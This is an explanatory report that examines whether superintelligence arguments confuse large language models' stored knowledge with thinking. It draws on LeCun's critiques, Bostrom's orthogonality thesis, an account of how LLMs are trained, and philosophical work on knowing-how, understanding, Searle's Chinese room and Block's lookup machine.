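# Knowing Facts and Thinking: The Objection That Superintelligence Arguments Confuse the Two

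## What does the objection say, and what is it aimed at?

Arguments about superintelligence concern machines that would greatly outperform people at almost every intellectual task, and what might happen if someone built one. Some critics reply that these arguments confuse having information with thinking. Their usual example is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text and underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT. The critics think people mistake the model's enormous store of facts for a mind, and then expect a larger store to become a greater mind.

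The best-known of these critics is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. The newsletter writer apattichis, in *Knowledge is Cheap. Intelligence isn't*, quotes him as warning people not to confuse the "superhuman knowledge accumulation and retrieval abilities" of current language models with "actual intelligence". The newsletter doesn't date the remark, but LeCun made the same point on 19 March 2025 in *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?*, an episode of Big Technology Podcast. He predicted systems that would answer any question a reasonable person might ask, so that using one would feel like sitting next to someone with a PhD. But he said the user would really have "a system with gigantic memory and retrieval ability", which cannot invent solutions to new problems as a PhD can.

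LeCun repeated the charge at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026, calling language models "mostly information retrieval systems", except in "a few domains" (Business Today, 2026). According to the session record, Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), he also compared them to a further stage of the printing press. He attributed the error to people who "tend to anthropomorphize" systems that reproduce certain human functions (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*). François Chollet, an AI researcher known for his work on measuring intelligence, had expressed a similar view in February 2024. He wrote that language models "work via memorization and interpolation", which he considered useful for known tasks but no help when a system must adapt to something new (reproduced in Willison, 2024).

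### The argument under attack

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence by what it can do, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. Müller and Cannon (2021) quote this definition and Bostrom's remarks on its scope in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. Bostrom left open how such an intellect would work and whether it would have conscious experience. In an endnote, he also set aside the question of "true intentionality", or whether the machine's internal states would be about anything. He thought they could be, and that the question was irrelevant to his purposes.

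Müller and Cannon reduce the standard argument for danger to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity, meaning a risk that could extend to human extinction.

Support for the opening premise goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities would therefore design better machines than people can, those machines would design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The claim about control is based on the idea that it is hard to control something more intelligent than oneself.

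Premise 2 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It blocks the comforting reply that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be good. Chess programs illustrate the idea, since they differ greatly in strength while all of them play for the same goal. Bostrom's own examples of possible final goals are counting grains of sand and making paperclips. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to an end, much as the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". (Müller and Cannon themselves think that the two premises need different senses of "intelligence", which is a separate complaint from LeCun's.)

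Critics seldom set their objection out in steps. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. Language models perform well because they store and retrieve what people have already written.
2. Storing and retrieving information is not thinking.
3. So the good performance of language models is no evidence that they think.
4. The belief that superintelligence is a realistic prospect rests on that performance.
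5. So the belief rests on a confusion of stored knowledge with thought.

The objection depends mainly on three of these steps, and each needs a different kind of support. Experiments can provide evidence on whether the models perform by storage and retrieval. The claim that storage and retrieval fall short of thinking is conceptual, and hardly anyone would deny it of an encyclopaedia. Step 4 is about how other people reason. It fits someone who extrapolates from a model's exam results to superintelligence, but it cannot fit Good, who wrote more than half a century before such results existed. Even if every step holds, the conclusion is only about the grounds for a belief, and a belief held on bad grounds can still be true. A critic needs a further argument to show that superintelligence is impossible or far off.

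### How a language model works

Whether "store and retrieve" fairly describes a language model depends on how the model works, which Lin (2026) describes in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability.

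The model acquires this ability in pretraining. Developers run it over a vast body of text, which LeCun put in 2025 at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ tokens, and adjust it so that the tokens that really do come next become more probable. The quantity they reduce is the cross-entropy, the average over the text of

−log *p*(next token | preceding tokens),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact followed. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, so the model improves most by removing its confident mistakes.

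Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly the parts of the network act on one another. Whatever the model has retained about France is spread through them. Lin stresses that pretraining produces an approximation to the probabilities of language given any context, including contexts that nobody has written before, rather than a table of canned completions. The charge that models only memorise is partly right, because they do sometimes reproduce training text word for word. Once training ends, developers freeze the weights, and the model keeps nothing from a conversation unless someone trains it again or stores the text elsewhere.

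A second kind of memory is the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. It serves as working memory and holds the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. Many products add a third kind, an external store such as a database or a search engine, and the software copies results from it into the context. Only the external store involves retrieval in the ordinary sense of fetching a stored document. When LeCun calls the model itself a retrieval system, he is stretching the word to cover something more like reconstruction from the weights.

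After pretraining, developers use instruction tuning to train the model further on examples of requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the kind they favour more likely. Both procedures alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation between LeCun and the Google executive James Manyika, describes a variant for programs and mathematical proofs. A computer can run or check these, so the system can score its own attempts without a human judge. This matters for the objection because a model trained this way improves by getting answers right, whether or not they resemble anything in its pretraining text.

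Developers have several further ways to get more out of a trained model. They can have it write out intermediate steps before it answers (chain of thought). Each step goes into the context, so later steps can build on it, and a longer chain uses more computation. They can add search, in which the model produces many candidate answers and a second component scores them and picks the best. They can also connect the model to tools. The surrounding software treats some outputs as commands, such as running code or querying a database, and adds the results to the next prompt. Lin points out that such a loop can act as a controller that makes decisions, even though each call to the model still predicts the next token. The phrase "it only predicts the next word" therefore accurately describes the pretraining objective but is a poor guide to what the whole system can do.

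### Four versions of the objection

Critics who agree that the models have knowledge without intelligence disagree about what is missing.

LeCun most often says that the models store information but do not reason. Big Medium's *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat* quotes an October 2024 *Wall Street Journal* profile of him, according to which the models' enormous memory lets them seem to reason when they are regurgitating what they absorbed in training. By reasoning he means what classical AI meant, which is searching through possible solutions until one passes a test for whether the problem is solved. "There's no search in a pure LLM", he says in the conversation with Manyika, and he regards generating many answers and selecting one as a very primitive form of search. He also thinks that strings of text are the wrong place for such systems to search. People who imagine turning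 a cube by 90 degrees about a vertical axis can tell without using words that it will look the same.

A critic making this objection has to show that the models fail on problems whose solutions their training did not supply, and that the written steps and the added search contribute nothing that counts as reasoning. Calling the search primitive does not show this, since an inefficient search is still a search. It is also awkward for the objection that LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, his slides for a lecture on 1 April, lists winning the International Mathematical Olympiad among the things AI can already do. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, so memorized solutions would be enough only if the new problems were close variants of old ones, which a critic would need to establish case by case.

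Other critics, and sometimes LeCun, say that the models perform without understanding. Understanding here means grasping how facts depend on one another well enough to say what would happen if one of them changed. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him as saying that current systems "fool us into thinking they are smart because they manipulate language" but are helpless in the physical world. He argues that they lack a world model, a component that takes the state of the world at time *t* and a possible action, and predicts the state at time *t* + 1. A system with this component could try out a plan internally before acting on it.

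The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has doubted language models for as long as they have existed. Like LeCun, he wants world models, but in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* he says that LeCun has misjudged what a world model must contain. Marcus thinks it needs explicit, structured and directly retrievable knowledge of time, space, causality and much else. He is therefore asking, in part, for a better store of knowledge, which is in tension with the complaint that a store of knowledge is all the models have. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, rejects that complaint altogether and, as apattichis reports, holds that present systems do understand in a real sense.

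A critic who makes this objection must show both that a machine lacks understanding and that this limits what it can do. Mistakes about the physical world don't establish the first claim, because a model with a patchy grasp of the world may still have an internal representation that supports predictions in new cases. On the second, some philosophers, including John Searle in his review of Bostrom's book, use "understanding" to mean an inner grasp that a machine could lack without behaving any differently. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require that grasp, so they still have to explain why a machine without it would be less capable or less dangerous.

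A different complaint is that the models know a great deal but learn inefficiently. In his slides, LeCun asks why AI cannot learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, and why agents need either massive simulation or enormous numbers of examples to imitate. He told Manyika that developers can pay experts to supply answers to common questions, but that there will always be a long tail of questions they did not cover, where a system that had seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid". According to apattichis, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that language models rely on a huge amount of human knowledge and do not learn from experience. Chollet goes furthest and measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

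The models clearly need a lot of data, but the critic has to show that this limits what they can achieve. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, regardless of how much practice it took, so a slow learner could meet the definition with enough practice. The complaint is stronger where practice is scarce, either because the situation has no precedent or because each trial takes months and nobody can simulate the result.

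Finally, some say that the models have information but no goals. Apattichis separates knowing, understanding and wanting, and finds wanting absent from language models. Lin similarly distinguishes competence at tasks from agency, and warns against treating a fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires. If this is right, even a very capable machine would seem to pose no danger, because it would want nothing. But the orthogonality thesis does not require a machine to form its own goals or care about them. A chess program pursues checkmate because someone built it to. The critic must therefore show that a system with no desires of its own cannot effectively pursue a goal it is given, and the loops of model and tools described above are built to pursue such goals. At Brown, LeCun complained that almost none of these "agentic" systems can predict the outcomes of their actions, and added that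 acting without such predictions might be dangerous.

### Present models, this kind of model, or any machine

Each of these may be a claim about today's models, about all models of this kind however much developers improve them, or about machines in general.

LeCun accepts that superintelligence will come, but disputes which kind of AI will lead to it and when. Fortune (2026) reports his view, from the Davos meeting in January, that language models and generative AI are not the path to human-level AI, let alone superintelligence. A month later, ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* quoted him as saying, "We will have superintelligence, no doubt. But not through LLMs". He told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. At Brown he allowed that within five years, at the very best,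 people might be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

Test results are enough to support a claim about today's models, but they go out of date. When LeCun said in March 2025 that language models could not solve new problems, he could cite only the models of that time, and later models may test differently. The standard argument is also about a realistic prospect of superintelligence, so a fault in present systems is relevant to when it might arrive but doesn't settle whether it will.

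To condemn a whole kind of system, a critic must explain what in its architecture or training would keep more data, more reinforcement learning and better search from fixing the fault. The critic also needs a consistent definition of that kind, and LeCun's is slippery. He describes systems that add search as "no longer pure LLMs". Taken strictly, his claim then excludes many of the systems people use, so their successes could not count against it. Someone worried about superintelligence has little reason to care whether the system that reaches it is a pure language model.

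A critic who makes a claim about all machines needs an argument about computation itself, of the kind Searle offered and LeCun would reject. Failures of particular language models are not enough, however many the critic collects.

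## How do philosophers separate knowledge, understanding and thinking?

Storing information is harder to distinguish from thinking in a system that answers questions than in an encyclopaedia, because philosophers disagree about what something must be able to do to know a fact, and about whether understanding is more than knowledge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) sets out the traditional analysis, on which a person knows a fact when they believe it, it is true, and they have a justification for believing it. The justification requirement excludes lucky guesses. Someone who bets that the tide will be high at noon, and wins, had a true belief but did not know. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Suppose a sailor reads in a normally reliable table that high tide is at noon. The printer used last year's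 figures by mistake, but they happen to be right for today. The sailor's belief is true and she has good reason for it, but most philosophers would say she doesn't know, because she is right by luck, and they call beliefs like hers "Gettiered".

None of these conditions requires her to do anything with the fact. According to the encyclopedia, a person can know that it is raining while knowing very little about why or about what rain is.

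### Knowing-that and knowing-how

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought this focus on facts left out most of what people mean by intelligence. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) imagined a clever chess player who tells a weak opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises and can recite them all, but still plays badly. He doesn't see which maxim fits the position, or he sees which one fits but can't apply it. Ryle concluded that no set of truths would turn him into a good player.

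Ryle's target was the intellectualist, who holds that acting intelligently means being guided by truths one has considered. An intellectualist could say that the weak player fails to think of the right maxim at the right moment. Ryle replied that this leads to an infinite regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs the argument from assumptions that come to this:

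1. Whenever people do something, they use their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact.
3. To use a fact, a person must first consider it.
4. Considering a fact is itself something a person does.

By assumption 1, a chess player about to move a bishop uses his knowledge of how to move it well. By assumption 2, this is knowledge of a fact, perhaps that bishops are strong on open diagonals. By assumption 3, he must consider that fact before he moves. But considering it is another thing he does, so by assumption 1 he needs to know how to consider it. That knowledge is also knowledge of a fact, which he must consider before the first, and so on without end, so he never moves the bishop. Since people do move bishops, at least one assumption is false, and Ryle rejected the second.

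Ryle made a similar argument about reasoning, borrowed from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion but can't see that one follows from the other. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this and can recite it, but he still doesn't see why the conclusion follows. Adding another statement about how the statements fit together doesn't help. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to move from some facts to others, not having an extra piece of information. If he was right, no quantity of stored statements could amount to an ability to reason, because using them requires reasoning.

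Ryle then argued that even knowledge of facts needs some know-how. Suppose a man can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley as part of a list, but when told how far the village of Nettlebed is from Henley, he cannot work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle thinks we would no longer say he knows the distance from Oxford to Henley. He has what Ryle calls "museum-possession" of the fact, but lacks the "workshop-possession" that would let him solve problems with it. Longworth (2025) examines whether factual knowledge is itself a capacity and, if so, what it enables people to do. By Ryle's standard, a critic who denies that a machine can use any of its countless facts should not grant that it knows them.

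Not every ability amounts to knowing-how. Ryle contrasted a circus seal, drilled to perform tricks blindly, with a recruit who learns to read maps and can find and correct his own mistakes. The Stanford entry gives the philosopher Katherine Hawley's example of Susie, who wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she absent-mindedly taps the packet, and the tapping annoys him. She reliably annoys Joe without knowing how to annoy him. Reliable success is therefore weaker evidence of know-how than it seems, until we know what produces it.

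### The intellectualist reply

For half a century most philosophers sided with Ryle. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reopened the debate in 2001 by arguing that knowing-how is a kind of knowing-that. They answered the regress argument by limiting its first assumption to intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses his knowledge of how to tumble, while a clumsy person who trips does not. Considering a fact need not be intentional. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without deliberately turning her mind to it. If considering a fact takes no know-how, the regress stops after one step. Carl Ginet had already objected to the third assumption in 1975, pointing out that people leaving a room turn the knob automatically. They act on their knowledge that this opens the door without putting the thought to themselves.

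Stanley and Williamson's positive argument starts from grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true when Mary knows a fact that answers the question of where to find one. "Mary knows how to make pasta" has the same form, so it should be true when she knows a fact that answers the question of how she could make it, and one recipe is enough. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*'s summary of their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows, "under a practical mode of presentation", that such-and-such is a way for her to ride one.

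The last phrase deals with an obvious counterexample. A swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her and now knows a fact that answers the question, but he still can't swim. The intellectualist says that the beginner knows the fact as an observer, whereas a swimmer knows it practically. Critics find this obscure or circular, and Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that it does not solve the problem. Carlotta Pavese defends the idea by comparing practical representations to computer programs. A program breaks a task into operations that the system can already perform and specifies how to combine them, so anyone who represents swimming in this way can swim. Her proposal makes the notion much clearer, but it does so by building an ability into the knowledge.

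Two further replies favour Ryle. The first is that grammar differs between languages. Russian has a verb for knowing how, *umetj*, that never takes a question or a that-clause, although intellectualists argue that accurate translation preserves their account. The second is that the regress can return in a new form, because applying the right maxim at the right time can be intelligent even when it isn't intentional, and intellectualists must then explain that intelligence too. Stanley later answered that automatic mechanisms apply the maxim, but *Problems with Intellectualism* argues that such mechanisms cannot adequately explain skilful action. Julia Tanney makes a similar complaint in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. She asks why the right fact is needed to explain intelligent action if a mechanism can apply it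 without any intelligence. She also thinks that the modern debate misreads Ryle, who used "knowing how" and "knowing that" in a technical sense against one opponent and was not sorting mental states into two types.

The two camps have moved closer in one respect. In *Skill*, Stanley and Williamson (2017) write that knowledge depends on skill, since a scientist knows that one theory is better than another through skill at assessing theories. Ryle had argued much the same about scientists.

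The objection to superintelligence arguments depends little on whether Ryle or the intellectualists are right. Intellectualists count the swimmer's knowledge as factual, but they still distinguish her from the beginner on the poolside, which is the distinction a critic needs. A critic cannot, however, argue that a system lacks skill because all its knowledge is knowledge of facts, since that assumes Ryle is right. It is better to look directly at what the system can do and how. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tries to do this through experiments in which language models show correct explanation without effective action, or the reverse.

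### What understanding adds

*Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) uses a standard case from the literature to separate knowing why from understanding why. A parent tells a child that faulty wiring caused a house fire. The child now knows why the house burned down, because she learned the cause from a reliable source, but she can't explain how wiring could start a fire.

The distinction between knowledge and understanding is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding, many scholars now think the Greek *episteme* is better translated as "understanding" than as "knowledge". For Aristotle, someone with *episteme* of a thing also grasped its cause or explanation. Modern philosophers largely neglected understanding until the end of the twentieth century, when Catherine Elgin, Linda Zagzebski and Jonathan Kvanvig revived interest in it.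 Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of the "explanatory and conceptual connections" between pieces of information, and thinks it has a value that knowledge lacks.

Philosophers disagree about where those connections are. Suppose someone wants to understand why an iron bar rusted. On the view associated with Carl Hempel, they grasp that a sentence about the rust follows from sentences about moisture, iron and a general law. On the rival view, they grasp what moisture does to iron, and the sentences only help them do so. Grimm (2014) takes the second view in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*. He argues that people primarily understand causal relationships in the world, or more broadly modal ones, which concern what is possible and what must be so, rather than propositions.

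This is why understanding enables people to answer what-if questions. Someone who grasps how a fire depended on a current in the wires can say whether it would have started with the power off, whereas the child can only guess. Robert Nozick wrote that understanding places a thing "in a network of possibility". According to Alison Hills, a person who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, give one in her own words, and work out what would follow if the reasons were different. Asking for her own words helps rule out repetition, though someone practised at paraphrasing might still pass without understanding.

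Understanding is different from the feeling of understanding. Hempel distrusted the notion of understanding because a poor explanation can satisfy people as well as a good one, as conspiracy theories often do. Henk de Regt answered by separating understanding from the feeling, which he considers neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

### Is understanding only more knowledge?

Duncan Pritchard thinks that understanding and knowledge of causes can each occur without the other. *Knowledge and understanding* (Pritchard, 2014) treats understanding as a kind of cognitive achievement. A child, for example, may know what caused an event without understanding why it happened. Pritchard also describes a man who asks a fire officer what caused a house fire and gets the right explanation. Unknown to the man, everyone else there in uniform is on the way to a fancy-dress party and would have told him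 something false. Pritchard says the man was too lucky to count as knowing the cause, but does understand why the house burned.

Elgin's argument for separating understanding from knowledge comes from science. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases by imagining molecules that take up no space. No such gas exists, yet a student who thinks in these terms understands why a sealed can bursts in a fire. Nobody can know a falsehood, so if the model is part of her understanding, not all of her understanding is knowledge. Others reply that the student knows which features of real gases the model represents accurately. Philosophers still dispute whether understanding has to be true, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* discusses the question separately for understanding why something is so and for understanding a whole subject.

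Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues instead that understanding is a kind of knowledge and that luck can spoil it as it can spoil other knowledge. This is plausible for some kinds of luck. If the fire officer had made up her explanation and it happened to be correct, few people would say that her listener understood the fire.

Paulina Sliwa defends the reduction of understanding to knowledge most directly. On her view, the child understands little about the fire because she knows little about it. If the child learns that damaged insulation can let a current heat the wires, and that wires that hot can ignite wood, she understands more because she knows more. Sliwa's opponents often reply that understanding comes in degrees and knowledge does not, since a person either knows a fact or doesn't. But knowledge of a subject also comes in degrees, because a person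 can know more or fewer of the facts about it. Intellectualists say something similar about partly knowing how to swim.

Wei's formal work helps to show what the reduction involves. Write *t* : *p* for "*t* explains *p*" and K for "the person knows that". An earlier logic represents knowing why *p* as

∃*t* K(*t* : *p*),

which means that there is an explanation that the person knows to be an explanation of *p*. Wei's own earlier logic represents understanding why *p* as

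∃*t*₁ ∃*t*₂ K(*t*₂ : (*t*₁ : *p*)),

which adds a second explanation of why the first one explains. For the child, *t*₁ is the faulty wiring, and the missing *t*₂ is the story about hot wires and wood. The second formula has a further level of explanation but still uses only the operator for knowledge. (Wei nevertheless considers understanding more than knowledge, and the 2026 system gives explanations grades, so that it can express that one person understands something better than another.)

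Ryle's pupil raises a problem for the reduction. The child could memorise *t*₂ too and recite both levels without being able to use either. Adding a third level would not help, for the same reason that another statement did not help the pupil. Sliwa's view is therefore convincing only if knowing the extra facts includes being able to use them, as in Ryle's workshop. Her opponents will say that this ability is what they meant by grasping. The disagreement is then largely about what counts as knowledge, though the cases of luck and of false models are still in dispute.

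Daniel Wilkenfeld offers a different account, in which understanding involves compression. As Wei explains the idea, a person who understands something has a compact representation from which they can recover what matters, rather than a long list of disconnected facts. For example, a list of every high tide at one harbour over a thousand years would have about 700,000 entries, but a few dozen numbers describing the local tidal rhythms are enough to reproduce most of it to a good approximation. Someone who understands the tides may hold fewer separate facts than someone who has memorised the list, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that understanding is simply more knowledge.

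### Thinking as a process

A sleeping person still knows the capital of France and understands how fires start. Thinking is different because it takes time and people can stop doing it. Tanney quotes Ryle's 1965 remark that thought is "something that we do, and do well or badly". In this report, thinking means using what one already knows or believes to reach new conclusions. This definition leaves open whether the process has to be conscious.

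Reasoning starts from what a person already knows, and its results add to that knowledge. Someone who works out the answer to a puzzle today can give the same answer from memory tomorrow. An observer who sees only the answer cannot tell whether thinking produced it.

Thinking is also distinct from intelligence. Ryle observed that "stupid thinking" is not a contradiction, since people can reason carelessly, and that a good cook can work intelligently without first reasoning through each step. This poses a difficulty for critics who call a system intelligent only if it searches through possible solutions, a requirement LeCun includes in his definition of reasoning. Ryle would agree that people sometimes search and plan, but he would deny that all intelligent performance requires it.

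Psychologists draw a related distinction. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into a fluid and a crystallised part. People use fluid intelligence to work out something new, such as which shape completes an unfamiliar pattern. They use crystallised intelligence in tasks that draw on stored knowledge and learned skill, such as vocabulary tests. Scores on the two kinds of test correlate, but fluid performance starts to decline earlier in adult life, while vocabulary holds up well.

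Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence doesn't match Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Long division is a skill, but for most adults it is part of crystallised intelligence. Cattell also thought that people build crystallised intelligence by using fluid intelligence to learn. A person's wide vocabulary is therefore fair evidence that they can learn and reason. This inference assumes that the vocabulary was acquired in that way, so it would not apply to something that acquired its words differently.

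### An example: the tides

Suppose a girl recites that there are two high tides a day. If she is only repeating sounds, she has no knowledge of tides. If she believes it because a good teacher told her, she knows a fact that is true of most coasts. If she hears that high tide was at nine this morning and expects another at about nine tonight, she has begun to use that fact. A ferryman who can time his crossing over a sandbank has practical knowledge, or knowing-how, though he may have no theory of tides.

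Her teacher now tells her that the Moon causes the tides. She knows why there are tides, but she may not understand why there are two a day when the Moon is on only one side of the Earth. Gravity weakens with distance, so the Moon pulls the near side of the Earth more strongly than the centre, and the centre more strongly than the far side. This stretches the ocean into two bulges, and a place on the coast passes through both as the Earth turns. The Moon also moves along its orbit, so it takes about 24 hours 50 minutes to return overhead, and high tides come about 12 hours 25 minutes apart.

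With some physics she can also say how strong the effect is. A moon of mass *M* at distance *d* pulls with a strength of *GM*/*d*², where *G* is the gravitational constant. For a planet of radius *r*, the difference between the pull on the near side and the pull on the centre is approximately

2*GMr*/*d*³.

Now she can answer what-if questions. If the Moon were twice as far away, its tides would be one-eighth as strong. Without the Moon, the Sun would still raise weaker tides.

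Then someone asks her about the tides on a planet just like the Earth, except that it has a second moon with half the mass of ours at half the distance, orbiting in the same direction. No list of the Earth's tides contains the answer, so she has to think. Halving the mass halves the effect, while halving the distance multiplies it by eight, so the smaller moon raises tides four times as high as the larger one does. Because it is closer, it also orbits faster. It returns overhead about every 26 hours 40 minutes, so its high tides come about 13 hours 20 minutes apart. When the moons line up, on the same side of the planet or on opposite sides, their tides add up to five times the height of our Moon's. When they are at right angles, the high tides of one meet the low tides of the other, and the combined tides are three times the height of our Moon's. Ignoring the Sun, she predicts that the largest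 tides will come about every seven and a half days.

She already knew, or could look up, every principle in this reasoning, but she did not know the conclusion. In Cattell's terms, she draws on crystallised intelligence for what she knows about gravity and on fluid intelligence to apply it to an unfamiliar planet. A classmate who memorises her answer could repeat it next week without doing this reasoning. Changing the question so that the second moon orbits backwards would be one way to detect this. Her account is idealised, because continents block the tidal bulges and real tides depend heavily on the shape of the sea floor, but if Elgin is right, it still gives her understanding.

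If Pritchard or Elgin is right, the girl who predicts the tides has understanding, which differs in kind from the knowledge of the girl who recites. A critic could then say that a system has knowledge but lacks understanding. The critic would have to show that understanding is missing, because someone who knows many facts may also grasp how they depend on one another.

If Sliwa is right, the difference between the girls is that one knows more of the relevant facts, including how they bear on one another, and can use them. On this view, a system that has knowledge without understanding knows too few of the relevant facts or connects them badly. This can be a serious flaw even in a system that stores an enormous number of facts. A million tide times, stored separately, do not include the rule that halving a moon's distance multiplies its tidal effect by eight. But a system can gradually learn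 more and connect what it knows better, so this flaw gives no reason to think that a system which starts with a store of facts could never come to understand them.

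## Could a machine that only looked up answers be thinking?

Changing the question would expose the classmate who memorised the answer about the second moon, but not a machine that had a stored answer to every question anyone might ask. Since the early 1980s philosophers have used imaginary machines to ask whether giving the right answers is ever enough for thinking. The best known is the American philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, although it does more than look up answers.

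### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) discussed a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People say he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions whether he did. Schank's program could answer such questions because it also held a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used "strong AI" to mean the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats computers as tools for studying the mind.

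To test strong AI, Searle imagined doing the program's work himself:

1. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and the symbols are squiggles to him.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with further rules about which Chinese symbols to hand back.
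4. Without telling him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program, and the symbols he hands back answers.
5. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his answers look just like a native speaker's.

Searle also answers questions about English stories equally well, and he understands those, but he does not understand a word of the Chinese. He does everything the computer does when it runs the program, so he concludes that running the program does not give the computer any understanding either.

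Searle applied this conclusion to every possible program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes this narrow conclusion from a broader one, that human minds are not computational systems at all. Searle thought that brains produce intentionality, or aboutness, through their biological causal powers. He accepted that some machines can think, since he counted the brain as a machine. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, he denied having shown that "a computer can't be conscious" and claimed only that implementing a program does not by itself guarantee mental contents.

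The room does more than look up answers. To answer the hamburger question, the man has to combine the story with the script, because neither contains the answer on its own. If thinking only meant using stored material to reach something new, the room would be doing some thinking. Searle objects that the man has not concluded anything about hamburgers, because the symbols mean nothing to him.

The usual response, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of this, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders can reply that he now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and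 one that understands Chinese. Searle objects that their only reason for believing in the Chinese one is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point at issue. He adds that his stomach also processes information at some level of description, so by the same reasoning we would have to say that it understands too.

Searle's answer relies on the doubtful assumption that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him can. Part of a person's brain uses small differences between the images in the two eyes to work out how far away a cup is, yet most people could not do that geometry or report that it is happening. If a language model used a hundred billion weights for each token, a man doing one multiplication a second would need about 3,000 years to produce one token, so our sense of what a man with a rule book would understand may also be a poor guide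 to a process of that size. Searle could reply that doing more of the same thing faster doesn't create meaning, and his opponents have not explained why it would.

This dispute depends heavily on whether understanding must be conscious. The man's evidence is that he isn't aware of understanding any Chinese. That settles the dispute only if any understanding in the system would have to be conscious, or at least available to him.

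### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that only looks up answers. He was arguing against the idea that intelligence consists in behaving in certain ways. That idea goes back to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time, such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which.

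Block first tried to improve the test, because judges are unreliable. They might reject an intelligent machine for its odd style, and they are easily fooled. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it could ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removed the judge from the definition. On his revised account, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He required only the capacity because an intelligent being might be paralysed, or might not want to show its intelligence.

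His machine has this capacity for an hour at a time. Programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that starts with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that starts with those three lines and types the fourth, and so on. If the judge asks about the planet with two moons, the list contains the right answer because a programmer worked it out beforehand. If the judge changes the question so that the second moon orbits backwards, the machine looks up another conversation.

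The machine passes any test of this length without working anything out. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. On this view, one system could be fully intelligent and another have no intelligence at all, even if they behaved alike in every actual and possible situation.

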